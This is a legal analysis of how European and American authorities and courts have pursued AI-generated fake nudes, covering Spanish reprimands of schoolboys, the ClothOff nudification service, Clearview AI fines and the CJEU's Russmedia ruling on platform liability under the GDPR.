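The AEPD then asked the mother where the picture had been shared, and specifically whether he had posted it in a group. In November she sent only the same screenshot again. The phone company named the account holder on 28 February 2024. On 25 March the account holder replied that their 13-year-old son used the number and that the picture was not on any social network or in the cloud. The AEPD searched the internet in May and found no trace of it.

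The AEPD knew who the boy was after five months. It did not open proceedings until 16 April 2025, more than a year later, and the only step it records in between is that search. The boy's family received the notice and filed no defence. Under Spanish law, the case would lapse unless the AEPD finished it within six months, so the decision came no later than October 2025, two years after the complaint.

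The AEPD held that the boy was the controller because he decided why and how to spread the picture. It did not establish who had made the picture, and did not need to, because sending a picture is itself processing. The boy had no lawful basis under Article 6(1). The AEPD also gave weight to the girl's age and to the sexual connotation of putting her real face on somebody else's naked body.

It chose a reprimand because he was 13. In its view, a reprimand would correct him without punishing him. The reprimand would take into account that a boy his age may not have fully understood that he was breaking the law, but still make clear to him that his behaviour was serious. Spain does not prosecute children under 14, even in juvenile courts, so data protection law may have been the only law under which a public authority could formally hold him responsible.

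The outcome for the girl was a finding that he had acted unlawfully. The AEPD did not order him to delete the picture, although the provision it relied on allows such orders. His parent did not say in the answer whether a copy remained on his phone.

Another boy avoided a reprimand after responding to the AEPD. The AEPD's *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento* on file EXP202406098 concerns a mocking sticker, not a nude, made from a photograph of a 13-year-old pupil. A boy under 14 had posted it in a WhatsApp group of about 30 pupils. The AEPD again treated him as a controller without a lawful basis. He responded that he had been sorry from the start and had apologised, and the AEPD closed the case because the investigation had already made him understand what he had done.

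### Whether the reasoning would survive a challenge

In its decisions on the fake nude and the sticker, the AEPD goes from the definition of a controller to the lack of a lawful basis without considering whether the GDPR applies to a child's WhatsApp messages. A lawyer for the 13-year-old who sent the fake nude would have raised that question first.

The AEPD found that he was "spreading" the picture by WhatsApp, but it had only one screenshot and no information about how many people had received it. At least one other person must have received it, since somebody took the screenshot. The number matters because a message to a single friend might have been exempt from the GDPR, while one to a class group probably would not have been.

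The AEPD could have relied on the Court of Justice's narrow reading of the exemption, which might have persuaded a court. But an authority normally has to prove the facts it relies on, and the AEPD had not shown that the picture went beyond a private exchange. An appeal against the reprimand could have succeeded or failed.

The Almendralejo fine looks safer. Together, the boys shared pictures of 20 girls in two WhatsApp groups, and some of the pictures ended up on public websites. A court would be unlikely to call that a household activity, although the redactions make it unclear how much of it this particular boy did.

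The AEPD did not mention Article 9 in the reprimand. This made no difference to the boy, but it means the decision does not help a depicted person who wants to use Article 9 against a website.

Sánchez Benítez suggests that the fine may have broken the rule against punishing someone twice for the same thing, because the juvenile court had already dealt with the boy. In Spain that rule can apply even when one penalty is criminal and the other administrative, but only if the person, the facts and the legal basis are all the same. The AEPD could argue that the legal basis was different, because the court punished an attack on the girls' dignity and the distribution of child pornography, while the AEPD punished the misuse of their data. That argument is reasonable, but it might not succeed. The objection doesn't apply to the 13-year-old, but it does apply to anyone whom a criminal court has already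 sentenced, so it could limit the use of GDPR fines in the cases serious enough to reach a court.

### Whether the fine was too low

The families disagreed about the fine. One father, whose daughter was 14 when the pictures circulated, told the newspaper ABC, "Destroying the mental health of my daughter has only cost them €1,200." She and her parents have needed therapy since, and she is afraid to go out in case she meets someone who has seen the images. Miriam Al Adib, the mother who first publicised the case, said she was satisfied with the juvenile court's judgment and wanted the boys educated, not made to pay. Particle.news reports that some families had received no formal notice of the fine and did not want the case revisited.

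ECIJA agrees with the father and calls the sum derisory given the damage such images can do and the difficulty of stopping their spread.

An earlier AEPD fine gives the critics some support. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records that in October 2023 the AEPD fined a private individual 10,000 euros for publishing someone's real intimate images on YouTube without consent. The AEPD relied on the same provision, Article 6(1), but the fine was five times as high. The difference does not show that the AEPD considers fakes less serious, because YouTube is open to everyone and the tracker's entry does not give the offender's age or circumstances.

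The boy's age is the main reason for a small fine. Article 83 of the GDPR requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and a schoolboy usually has no income, so his parents pay, and a much larger fine would mostly punish them. This boy had already received a year's supervised liberty for the same events, a far heavier consequence than 2,000 euros. A fine of 10,000 euros would probably have added little.

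A better criticism is that the AEPD announced a fine for only one boy, when the juvenile court had dealt with 15. In November 2025, reporters expected more decisions because there were so many victims. But infringements of this kind expire after three years under Spanish law, so by about September 2026 it should have been too late to start new proceedings over the original messages.

The company behind the tool paid nothing. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* on ClothOff records that the agency had opened a file on the app in February 2024 and later closed it.

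### Getting the picture removed

People depicted in these images usually want them removed more urgently than they want anyone fined. The AEPD runs a priority channel (*Canal Prioritario*), a fast track for removing sensitive material, such as sexual images, from the internet. It can order removal as a provisional measure before it has decided who broke the law, and sometimes before it knows who posted the image.

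Few cases go through the channel. The AEPD counts 49 urgent interventions through it in 2025, out of nearly 31,000 complaints of all kinds. The 49 cover every type of sensitive content, not only AI-generated images. According to its annual report, the *Memoria anual 2025*, the AEPD passed another 52 complaints from the channel to its advice line for education and young people because they did not meet the channel's requirements. Those complainants received information rather than a removal order.

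According to a Spanish government report published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, one in five young people in Spain say someone shared AI-made nudes of them on social networks while they were minors. This figure is self-reported and may be too high. Even if the true share were a small fraction of it, there would be far more victims than a channel with 49 interventions a year has dealt with.

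An AEPD removal order can take effect within a day, but the AEPD can take months to issue it. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* on file EXP202503188 concerns a TikTok profile that impersonated a woman and showed her in her underwear. According to the complaint, someone had repeatedly shared intimate material of her, using deepfake technology, and had earlier used Facebook and dating sites. The AEPD ordered TikTok to remove the content on 27 February 2025, and it was gone the next day. The AEPD had known about the matter since 19 November 2024, 100 days before the order.

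The AEPD acted much faster in the mocking sticker case. One week after the complaint, it told the parents of the boys involved to remove the pictures from their phones and from the WhatsApp groups. One mother did so that day, and the other boy's father confirmed removal about three weeks later. The AEPD later made the order permanent even though it dropped the case against his son. An order to a parent works when the AEPD knows which phone the picture came from, but it cannot remove copies that other pupils have saved.

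These cases often fail because the person responsible cannot be identified. TikTok never told the AEPD who was behind the profile. The AEPD then asked the criminal court that was already investigating, but the court had not identified the person yet either, so the AEPD closed its file.

The same thing happened in a school case, file EXP202406403. In February 2024 someone reported that pupils had received a link to an explicit AI-made image of a classmate. The link no longer worked when the AEPD checked it, so the agency rejected the complaint for lack of evidence. In April pupils received an email with a full nude of a girl attached, and the AEPD opened an investigation. The sender had used a Swiss encrypted email service, which said Swiss law allowed it to answer only requests from law enforcement. An American platform for programmers, apparently the host of the earlier link, told the AEPD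 to go through the US Department of Justice under a legal assistance treaty. The complainant could not supply a copy of the email or the image. The AEPD's *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* records that the investigation ended without identifying anyone responsible.

The 13-year-old was caught because he used a Spanish phone number that his parent had registered. Anyone who opens an anonymous account abroad has a good chance of escaping the AEPD.

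### Poland's referral to prosecutors

Poland's data protection authority, UODO, has passed similar cases to prosecutors. In one, an elementary school pupil's classmates had used AI to turn her photograph into a nude and shared it within their group. UODO's president, Mirosław Wróblewski, took the matter to the Prosecutor General.

He did much the same for a teacher in March 2026. Someone had used AI to make a nude image from her photograph and posted it under one of her social media posts. According to UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office has notified the prosecutor's* (2026), he reported the case to a prosecutor's office in Warsaw under Article 107 of Poland's 2018 data protection act. Article 107 makes it a crime to process personal data without permission, punishable by a fine, restriction of liberty or up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must pursue the offence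 on their own initiative, so the victim doesn't have to bring a case herself.

UODO interprets "without permission" to mean without a ground under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR. Whether someone has committed the crime therefore depends on the same analysis that the AEPD applied to the two Spanish boys, and a defendant could presumably raise the household exemption in the same way. The exemption might help the pupil's classmates if they kept the image within a small group, but it would not help whoever posted the teacher's picture publicly.

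The Polish route has the clear advantage that prosecutors and police can make the kind of request that the Swiss email company told the AEPD it would answer. It also avoids a separate administrative fine on top of a criminal sentence. But a criminal clause with a prison term is poorly suited to elementary school children, and a referral does not itself take the picture down. UODO's announcement about the teacher does not include the outcome of the pupil's case.

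## ClothOff: enforcement against an operator that cannot be found

The boys in Almendralejo used a nudification tool called ClothOff, according to The Irish Times, and a girl in New Jersey says her classmates used it on her in the same year. Press reports in July 2025 put its annual budget at about three million euros and linked the company behind it to at least ten similar services. Spain and Italy have both investigated it under the GDPR, and the New Jersey girl is suing. No authority or court appears to have collected any money from ClothOff, which was still running in January 2026.

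Spain's AEPD and Italy's Garante reached opposite results within a few months of each other. The AEPD closed its file because it could not identify the operator, while the Garante named a company in the British Virgin Islands and ordered it to stop.

### Sixteen months of tests and letters in Spain

The AEPD opened file EXP202402475 on its own initiative on 28 February 2024. According to ClothOff's privacy policy, the service collected only users' email addresses. But because ClothOff also reserved the right to delete any content, the AEPD inferred that ClothOff could probably see the photographs as well. The AEPD also doubted that anything kept children from using the service.

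Inspectors tested the website on 8 March. A full-screen notice stated that visitors had to be over 18, could not use pictures of minors or of anyone who had not given permission, and were solely responsible for what they made. Visitors could accept all of these terms with one click. The inspectors logged in with a Google account, uploaded a photograph of a person, pressed a button labelled "Desvístete" ("get undressed") and received a picture of the same person naked.

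ClothOff also promised on its website that it kept no data, but when the inspectors checked a day later, the nude was still available at its own address on the site's domain. They could also open it in a different browser after copying the values of two cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning user. By 11 March they could no longer reach that picture. They then repeated the test with a second photograph and needed to copy only one cookie.

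ClothOff must therefore have kept the first nude on its server for at least a day. The AEPD does not draw this conclusion in its decision and notes only that the site claims not to store photographs, but it may be the most useful finding in the file. An operator can hardly argue that it holds no personal data when an inspector can retrieve a nude from its server a day after it was generated. The person depicted could also have asked ClothOff to erase the stored image.

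ClothOff's terms of service described the website as intended for personal, non-commercial use. That wording resembles the household exemption, which might help a user but not the operator.

It was much harder to identify the operator. The privacy policy did not name a controller. The contact page gave a postal address, but an archived copy from a month earlier gave a different one. Public records for the domain name showed the registrar, the company through which the owner had registered it, but did not fully identify the owner.

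In April 2024 the AEPD asked Estonia's data protection authority whether a particular Estonian company was connected to ClothOff. If so, Estonia would probably have led the case and Spain would have had an EU company to pursue. The Estonian authority replied in May that it had found no connection in public sources and had written to the company. It said it would report back, but the AEPD heard nothing more.

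In November 2024, the inspectors noticed that the registrar had a representative in the EU, which Article 27 of the GDPR requires of most foreign companies that fall under the regulation. The representative replied within three weeks and named an organisation as the domain's owner. In December another company, which said it was the correct contact, gave the name and address of an individual. The AEPD redacted all these names in the published decision.

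The next recorded step came more than four months later, on 23 April 2025. By then clothoff.io no longer worked and the same service was running at clothoff.info, where one page mentioned the organisation that the registrar's representative had named. The AEPD wrote to the organisation and the individual by international post and sent two emails. At least one email bounced. The letter to the individual came back because the address was incomplete, and the postal system still listed the letter to the organisation as in transit when the AEPD closed the file.

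Inspectors tested the service again in late May. Depending on the account, the website demanded payment or offered a free "mini bikini" version. The Telegram bot made non-paying users wait 24 hours and let them forward the result to other Telegram users.

The decision to close the file is undated. The last step it records, a check on what two cookies were for, took place on 20 June 2025. The 18 months that Spanish law allows for a preliminary investigation would have run out on 28 August 2025, so the AEPD probably closed the file that summer. Its stated reason was that it could not identify the party presumed responsible. It also ordered its staff to notify the individual and the organisation whose names are blacked out in the decision.

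### An urgent order in Italy

The Garante started later but moved much faster. On 6 August 2025 it sent a formal request for information to AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. Eight weeks later, on 1 October, it adopted urgent order no. 574, which declared the company's processing unlawful and immediately restricted it for users in Italy.

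*The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff* (Liguori and Ciapparelli, 2025) lists three grounds for the order. One was that the company had no effective measures to stop minors from using the service or anyone from uploading photographs of children. ClothOff stated on its website that processing images of minors was impossible, but the girls in Almendralejo were all under 18.

The Garante also cited the lack of proper technical and organisational safeguards for personal data, including what it regarded as biometric data of the people in the uploaded pictures. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports that these people had not consented and that nobody had told them how the service would use their images. It also reports that the company allegedly failed to give the Garante adequate documentation.

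The last ground was that the word "Fake", which ClothOff printed on its pictures, was barely visible and easy to remove. The Garante considered this unfair and a failure of accountability. It also cited the preamble to the EU's AI Act on labelling AI-generated content, although the labelling duty did not yet apply and Italy has given its cybersecurity agency the power to enforce the Act.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Garante found infringements of Articles 5(1)(a) (lawfulness, fairness and transparency), 5(2) (accountability) and 25 (data protection by design). Article 9 is not listed, despite the reference to biometric data.

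The watermark ground is the weakest. A bolder "Fake" would have made the picture less deceptive, but the woman in it would still have had no say over it. More generally, an order based on missing safeguards suggests that the operator could add them and continue. The more basic objection is that the operator has no lawful basis for generating nude images of people who have not agreed. The new EU ban on nudification tools makes that objection less important for the future.

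### Why Italy could act where Spain stopped

The Garante restricted ClothOff's processing under Article 58(2)(f). The authority must address such a restriction to someone, but the addressee need not answer letters, admit anything or have an office in Europe. If a company ignores a request for information, the authority can decide on the evidence it already has. In ClothOff's case, anyone could collect the main evidence by visiting the website.

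To impose a fine, the authority must also give the company a chance to defend itself and set an amount proportionate to the infringement, for which it would normally want to know the company's size. The AEPD seems to have treated the matter as preparation for a penalty case, and it would not go further without identifying the culprit.

Yet the AEPD had two names as well, one of them an organisation that appeared both in the registrar's information and on ClothOff's website. This may well have been the company that the Garante addressed a few months later, but the redactions prevent a comparison. The AEPD can also order provisional measures before it knows who is responsible, as it did when it told TikTok to take down the profile impersonating a woman. So Spanish law probably did not stop the AEPD from issuing an order like Italy's.

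The AEPD's caution is partly defensible. It noted that ClothOff had repeatedly changed the entity and location given on its website. The person listed as a domain's owner may be a paid stand-in or someone whose identity the real owner has used, and a court could annul an order against the wrong party. The AEPD may also have thought an order pointless if nobody would read it.

That last reason is weaker than it looks, because the addressee is not the only one who learns of an order. When a public authority issues an order against a named company, app stores, payment firms and courts elsewhere learn that it has found the service unlawful. If it closes the file instead, they learn only that it found nobody to hold responsible.

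Because ClothOff's operator has no known establishment in the EU, no lead authority could act for all the member states. The Italian order therefore protects only people in Italy, and perhaps not all of them. Summaries of the order refer to the data of Italian users. Read literally, that would exclude an Italian woman if someone in Austria uploaded her photograph.

### What the order changed

ClothOff remained available after the order, though perhaps not to everyone. In January 2026, TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake* reported that both major app stores had removed it and most social platforms had banned it, but that people could still use it on the web and through a Telegram bot. In December 2025, two months after the order, the Garante issued a public warning to users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and ClothOff, so it seems to have assumed that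 Italians could still reach ClothOff. Neither TechCrunch nor the Garante tested the website from an Italian connection, so the operator may have blocked some visitors.

In July 2026, nine months after the order, the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* still described it as a provisional restriction and mentioned no final decision or fine against the company.

The Garante has had better results with companies that want to do business in Italy. When it restricted ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, made changes the authority had asked for and was back within about a month. OpenAI had customers and a reputation to protect, whereas ClothOff's operator was already hiding. The operator could in theory face a further fine of up to 20 million euros for disobeying the order, several times the annual budget the press reported, but the Garante would have to find the operator to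 collect it.

The GDPR gives data protection authorities powers over controllers and processors. An internet provider that only carries traffic to ClothOff is neither for these images, so an authority that wants providers to block a website needs a power under another law or must persuade another body to use its own.

Other companies, whose services ClothOff has used, could do more. New Jersey 101.5, a radio station, reports that X, Discord, Google and YouTube have all banned ClothOff. But when the Spanish inspectors tested the new domain in April 2025, they could still log in with a Google account. Press reports also say that ClothOff disguised payments by sending them through fake websites, which PayPal repeatedly banned. These measures hinder the operator but have not closed ClothOff, since it can open another domain or payment page more quickly than a regulator can write a decision.

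Large platforms can remove an individual picture quickly, even when nobody knows who posted it. In another Spanish file, AI-00144-2024, the AEPD got content taken down almost immediately. TikTok then failed to answer five requests to identify the person who posted it, and two courts and a prosecutor's office could not help either. In another case, a dating advertisement used someone's photograph and phone number without permission. The advertisement came down, but the AEPD had to look for the website's owner through the domain registrar and eventually closed the file.

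The Italian figures also suggest that anonymity is common in intimate-image abuse more broadly. In 2025, the Garante received 854 reports about the sharing, or threatened sharing, of intimate material. The most common type of report concerned blackmail by an unidentified stranger.

### San Francisco and the domain registrars

San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, took a different approach by suing the owners of 16 of the most visited nudification websites at once. He filed the suit on 15 August 2024 on behalf of the people of California. He relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices. He sought the removal of the websites, a permanent ban on running similar ones, and civil penalties.

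Press reports have listed ClothOff among the 16, but Tech Policy Press' *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Et Al* (2024) does not include its operator among the original named defendants or those identified later. The original complaint also covered 50 unnamed "Doe" defendants, a device that lets a plaintiff sue first and name them later.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told Fortune (2024) that she expected the city's lawsuit to be difficult because so many of the defendants were outside the United States. If they ignored it, she said, the city could win by default and obtain orders affecting the companies that register domain names. The operator's web address depends on these companies, which can be reached even if the operator cannot.

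According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), some registrars and registries were willing to help take the websites down during the investigation, without waiting for an order. By June 2025, ten websites were offline or no longer accessible in California. The city had reached its first settlement, with Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two of them. Briver agreed to a permanent ban and a payment of $100,000, which went to the City Attorney's Office rather than to the women and girls in the pictures. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the payment equaled the maximum penalty for only 40 violations.

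By February 2026 the count had risen to 11 websites and two settlements. The city had served eight defendants and expected default judgments against at least three companies, Chiu said in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Eighteen months after the lawsuit began, the city was still trying to serve one man.

Eleven closures are more than any data protection authority has achieved against these tools, but "no longer accessible in California" can mean that a website blocks only Californian visitors. The count also does not show how many operators reopened under a new name, as ClothOff did when it moved from .io to .info.

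Two of the three companies facing default, Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ, have the legal form of Estonian private companies. If they ran nudification websites from Estonia, the GDPR would apply to them, and Estonia's data protection authority would take the lead and could look them up in the company register. Yet an American city prosecutor had to pursue them.

In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that eight of them were in Apple's store and five in Google's. The letters are demands, despite the word "ordered" in Tate's headline, and the companies can refuse them unless a court rules otherwise. Unlike ClothOff's operator, though, both companies can be found, and they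 have lawyers and a good deal to lose.

### The New Jersey student's case

The New Jersey lawsuit names ClothOff's operator. The plaintiff was 17 when she and her parents sued in federal court in October 2025, with the help of a trial lawyer, Shane Vogt, and a Yale Law School clinic. She says that in 2023 a classmate used ClothOff to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a nude. Boys at the school shared such pictures of her and other girls.

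In Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, Vogt said the plaintiff had first sued over the use of the tool, mainly to find out what had happened and which pictures of her the boys had used. That case relied partly on federal child pornography laws, so people involved invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, which made it very difficult to learn anything from them. A serious criminal law can therefore make it harder for the depicted person to get information, even as it strengthens her claim.

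The new case is against two people in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the service, and AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., the company the Garante had addressed a few weeks earlier. Telegram is a "nominal defendant", presumably so that a court order can cover the ClothOff bots on its network.

According to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), the family claims that the defendants failed to build in the safeguards needed to prevent sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. Vogt also thinks product liability law, which makes companies answer for defective goods, gives her grounds to sue. That theory resembles the Italian order, since both concern the operator's fault in designing the tool.

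She wants the court to have the website removed from the internet and to make the company destroy all the nude images it holds of her. TechSpot's *Teen sues ClothOff developer over fake nude images* reports the developer's reply that ClothOff cannot process pictures of minors and saves no data. If it saves no data, the company has no images to destroy. The Spanish tests are evidence against that claim, at least for March 2024, and her lawyers could use them because the AEPD has published them.

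The complaint also alleges that several other nudification tools use ClothOff's software through an API, which lets one program use another. If so, shutting down ClothOff itself would also disable those tools, but taking away its domain name would not.

The lawsuit can't get far until the court is satisfied that the defendants have had proper notice. In January 2026, TechCrunch reported that the plaintiff's lawyers were having trouble finding them.

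Under US federal rules, a judge can allow a plaintiff to notify a foreign defendant by email or through a website. *Federal Court Approves Email and Website Service on Foreign Defendant*, a note by Kalish and Madara on a patent case in the same New Jersey court, gives the three conditions: no treaty may forbid the method, it must be reasonably likely to reach the defendant, and the plaintiff must have made a good-faith effort to use the ordinary channels. The patent owner lost its first request because it had not presented enough facts. It succeeded after showing that, despite reasonable diligence, it could not confirm the defendant's address in China.

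ClothOff's two corporate addresses and repeated moves would help the student meet the third condition. Email might not meet the second, since at least one of the AEPD's messages to ClothOff's published email addresses bounced. A notice sent through a working ClothOff bot or contact form would probably be more convincing.

If the court accepts the notice and nobody appears, she can ask for a default judgment. Pfefferkorn's point about domain registrars would also apply to her case, and she might get the website taken down. She would still have to find assets to collect any damages.

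In Pennsylvania, more than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school and several AI companies that they could not identify even by name, according to Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students*.

### Clearview AI and the problem of collecting a fine

If the Garante fined ClothOff's operator, the experience with Clearview AI suggests that it might collect little. Clearview is an American company that has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search engine for them, mainly to police forces. Datenschutz notizen cites the European bans on Clearview as a sign that authorities are increasingly willing to stop unlawful services, but the company has not complied with their orders.

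It should be an easier target than ClothOff. It has a known address, named executives and paying customers, and nobody disputes who runs it.

| Country | Year | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order; no known payment |
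| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Threat of up to €5.1 million more; no known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | A tribunal cancelled it in 2023; a higher tribunal revived the case in 2025 |

The four EU fines come to 90.5 million euros, or 95.7 million with the extra French penalty. Clearview argues that the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It lost the right to appeal the Dutch fine because it did not formally object, but that did not give the Dutch authority a way to collect the money. By contrast, the Garante collected more than 37 million euros in fines in 2025, which suggests that it can generally get companies to pay.

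Authorities have few ways to enforce such a fine abroad. Most American states have laws for recognising foreign money judgments, but those laws exclude fines and other penalties. Compensation awarded by a European court under Article 82 of the GDPR would not fall under that exclusion, so a depicted person might be able to collect in America where a regulator could not. An American court would still ask whether the European court had proper jurisdiction over the company. To collect from ClothOff, the person would also have to find out where it keeps its money.

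The Dutch data protection authority announced in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A manager facing prosecution in Austria may have to stop travelling to Europe, a consequence that a company with no European office would otherwise escape. The same approach might work against ClothOff's alleged operators if prosecutors could prove who they were.

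Clearview's appeal against the British fine has produced the most detailed ruling on whether such a company is subject to the law. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were law enforcement and security bodies of foreign states, whose activities the regulation does not cover. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, holding that selling to a foreign government does not exempt a private company from data protection law. It also held that Clearview's processing was "related to" monitoring people's behaviour in the UK even if its customers did the monitoring. The case then had to go back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal, so the ruling did not by itself make the fine payable.

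The judgment does not bind courts in the EU, though the EU GDPR is worded much the same way. It is of limited use against nudification tools, because a tool that undresses the person in one photograph and deletes the image a few days later is not obviously monitoring anyone. An authority would do better to rely on the other test in Article 3(2), which is whether the company offers its services to people in Europe.

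Clearview has made its largest concession in the United States. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act forbids companies to collect scans of people's faces without written consent and lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Clearview's database was so large that the possible damages were far more than the company could pay. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people in the class action a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at the valuation used in the settlement.

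The payout depends on a future event, such as a sale or stock market listing of Clearview, or on a court-appointed representative choosing a share of its revenue instead. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its practices. Still, the class members got a claim on the company's value, which no European authority has obtained. This was possible because the court could reach Clearview, which had a valuable business and chose to negotiate. ClothOff's operator has so far given no sign that it will appear in court in the New Jersey student's case.

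## Russmedia: when the website that hosts the image is responsible

A depicted person can often find the website that shows an image even if they cannot find its maker or the operator of the tool. Under the EU's long-standing hosting exemption, a service that only stores what its users upload is not liable for it if it doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it does. In *Russmedia*, which did not involve AI, the CJEU held that this exemption does not protect a marketplace from its duties under the GDPR, and that those duties include checking some advertisements before they appear.

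### Seven years over one advertisement

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her telephone number and photographs used without her consent. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2025), Russmedia removed the advertisement less than an hour after she asked. Other advertising websites had copied it, naming publi24.ro as the source, and it was still on those sites when the case reached the CJEU.

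The woman sued Russmedia, and a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her 7,000 euros in non-material damages for the harm to her image, honour, reputation and private life and for the unlawful use of her data. A second court reversed the award, finding that Russmedia had not written the advertisement, had no duty to check what users posted and had acted quickly. She appealed, and in June 2023 the Court of Appeal in Cluj asked the CJEU how the GDPR and the hosting exemption interact.

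The CJEU answered on 2 December 2025, more than seven years after the advertisement appeared. It interpreted the law but left the court in Cluj to decide her claim for compensation.

### Why the marketplace was a controller

The anonymous advertiser was plainly a controller. Russmedia was a harder case, because it had no influence on the text and did not know it was false. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had proposed treating the marketplace as only a processor of the data in its users' advertisements.

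The Court disagreed. It asked who had decided to publish the data online, which is a separate question from who wrote the advertisement. Russmedia's terms of use allowed it to copy, distribute, modify and translate users' content, pass it to partners and remove it without giving a valid reason. From these terms, the Court concluded that Russmedia published advertisements at least partly for its own commercial purposes. Russmedia also helped determine the means of publication by providing the marketplace. An operator that sets the headings, order or duration of advertisements decisively influences how the data spread.

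Russmedia was responsible even though it did not share the advertiser's malicious aim. The Court added that by accepting anonymous advertisements, Russmedia had made it easier to publish people's data without their consent.

The Court's reliance on the terms of use is open to criticism. Many websites reserve broad rights over users' content and never use most of them, and the judgment does not identify any occasion when Russmedia exploited this woman's photographs. A website might try to avoid responsibility by narrowing its terms, but it would still choose how to arrange and display the posts, and a commercial website would still earn money from them.

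### What the website should have checked

The Court treated the false claim about the woman as special category data. It read the definition broadly because Article 9 exists to prevent particularly serious interference with private life. If the definition excluded false claims, she would have had less protection than if the advertiser had told the truth.

Articles 24 and 25 require a controller to build compliance into a service when designing it. The operator must therefore find advertisements with sensitive data before publication and refuse them unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. This duty applies where the operator "knows or ought to know" that users are generally liable to post such advertisements. The operator must also collect and verify the advertiser's identity to check whether the advertiser is the person in the advertisement.

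The Court gave two main reasons for the identity check. A website can't tell whether the person concerned has consented if it doesn't know who is posting. Article 26 also requires joint controllers to agree on how to divide their duties, which they can't do if one is anonymous to the other.

These duties require "appropriate" measures, and courts must judge whether measures are appropriate by the nature of the service and the risks involved. The CJEU did not say what technology would be good enough, or how many unlawful advertisements a reasonable system may miss.

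### What the website must do about copies

Article 32 requires controllers to keep personal data secure. The Court held that an operator publishing sensitive data must consider all available technical measures that could block copying, but it did not name any. A website can make automated copying harder, but it can't stop a visitor from taking a screenshot.

The Court accepted that no security is perfect. If copies appear elsewhere, that does not by itself prove that the operator's measures were inadequate, and the operator must have a chance to show that they were appropriate. The Cluj court has to decide whether Russmedia's measures were appropriate.

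If Russmedia itself passed the material to partners, as its terms allowed, it would in principle be the sole controller for that transfer and could not blame the anonymous advertiser. The Romanian court had not said whether this happened.

### Why the hosting exemption did not help

Russmedia relied on a liability exemption in the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000. Article 1(5)(b) of that directive excludes matters covered by data protection law, but Article 2(4) of the GDPR seems to preserve the exemption, since it leaves the directive's liability rules unaffected. The Court reconciled the two provisions by holding that an operator can still use the exemption against other claims, but not for breaches of the GDPR duties at issue.

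Russmedia may therefore still be able to rely on the exemption against the woman's claims about honour and image, but not against her claim about personal data, even though all of them concern the same advertisement.

The exemption is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The law firm Reed Smith reads the judgment as meaning that the DSA's exemptions do not displace GDPR duties either. Loschelder (2026), another law firm, expects the same result as under the old directive because the DSA, too, gives way to the GDPR under Article 2(4)(g). August Debouzy's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* also says the reasoning very likely still applies, and the wording of the DSA supports all three views.

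The main change for a depicted person is that the website can owe her compensation for harm done before she complained, or even knew about the advertisement, because under *Russmedia* it may have broken the law as soon as the advertisement went online. Under the exemption, removing the advertisement within an hour of her complaint would normally have been a complete defence to a claim for damages.

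### From a false advertisement to a fake nude

The woman in Cluj was in much the same position as someone who finds a fake nude of herself on a public website. The table compares her case with a fake nude on a large commercial social network.

| Feature | The advertisement on publi24.ro | A fake nude on a large social network |
|---|---|---|
| Person who posted it | Anonymous | Often anonymous |
| Consent of the person shown | None | None |
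| Photographs | Real | Altered or invented |
| Reason the data may be sensitive | The advertisement claimed that she sold sex | The picture shows her naked or having sex |
| Operator's commercial interest | Broad rights over users' content | Usually similar rights, and advertising next to posts |
| Control over who sees it | Headings, order and duration | A feed ranked by software |
| Number of items to check | Classified advertisements on one national site | Millions of posts a day |

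The Court's reasoning on who is a controller carries over well to social networks. Software that chooses which posts each user sees has more influence over how an image spreads than a marketplace's headings do. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, argue that the decision is not limited to classified advertisements. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as “landmark” GDPR judgment* urges caution, because the case combined a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and an operator that the Court had found to be a controller. A fake intimate image on a commercial social network could well involve all three, although whether it is sensitive data is arguable, particularly if it does not show nudity.

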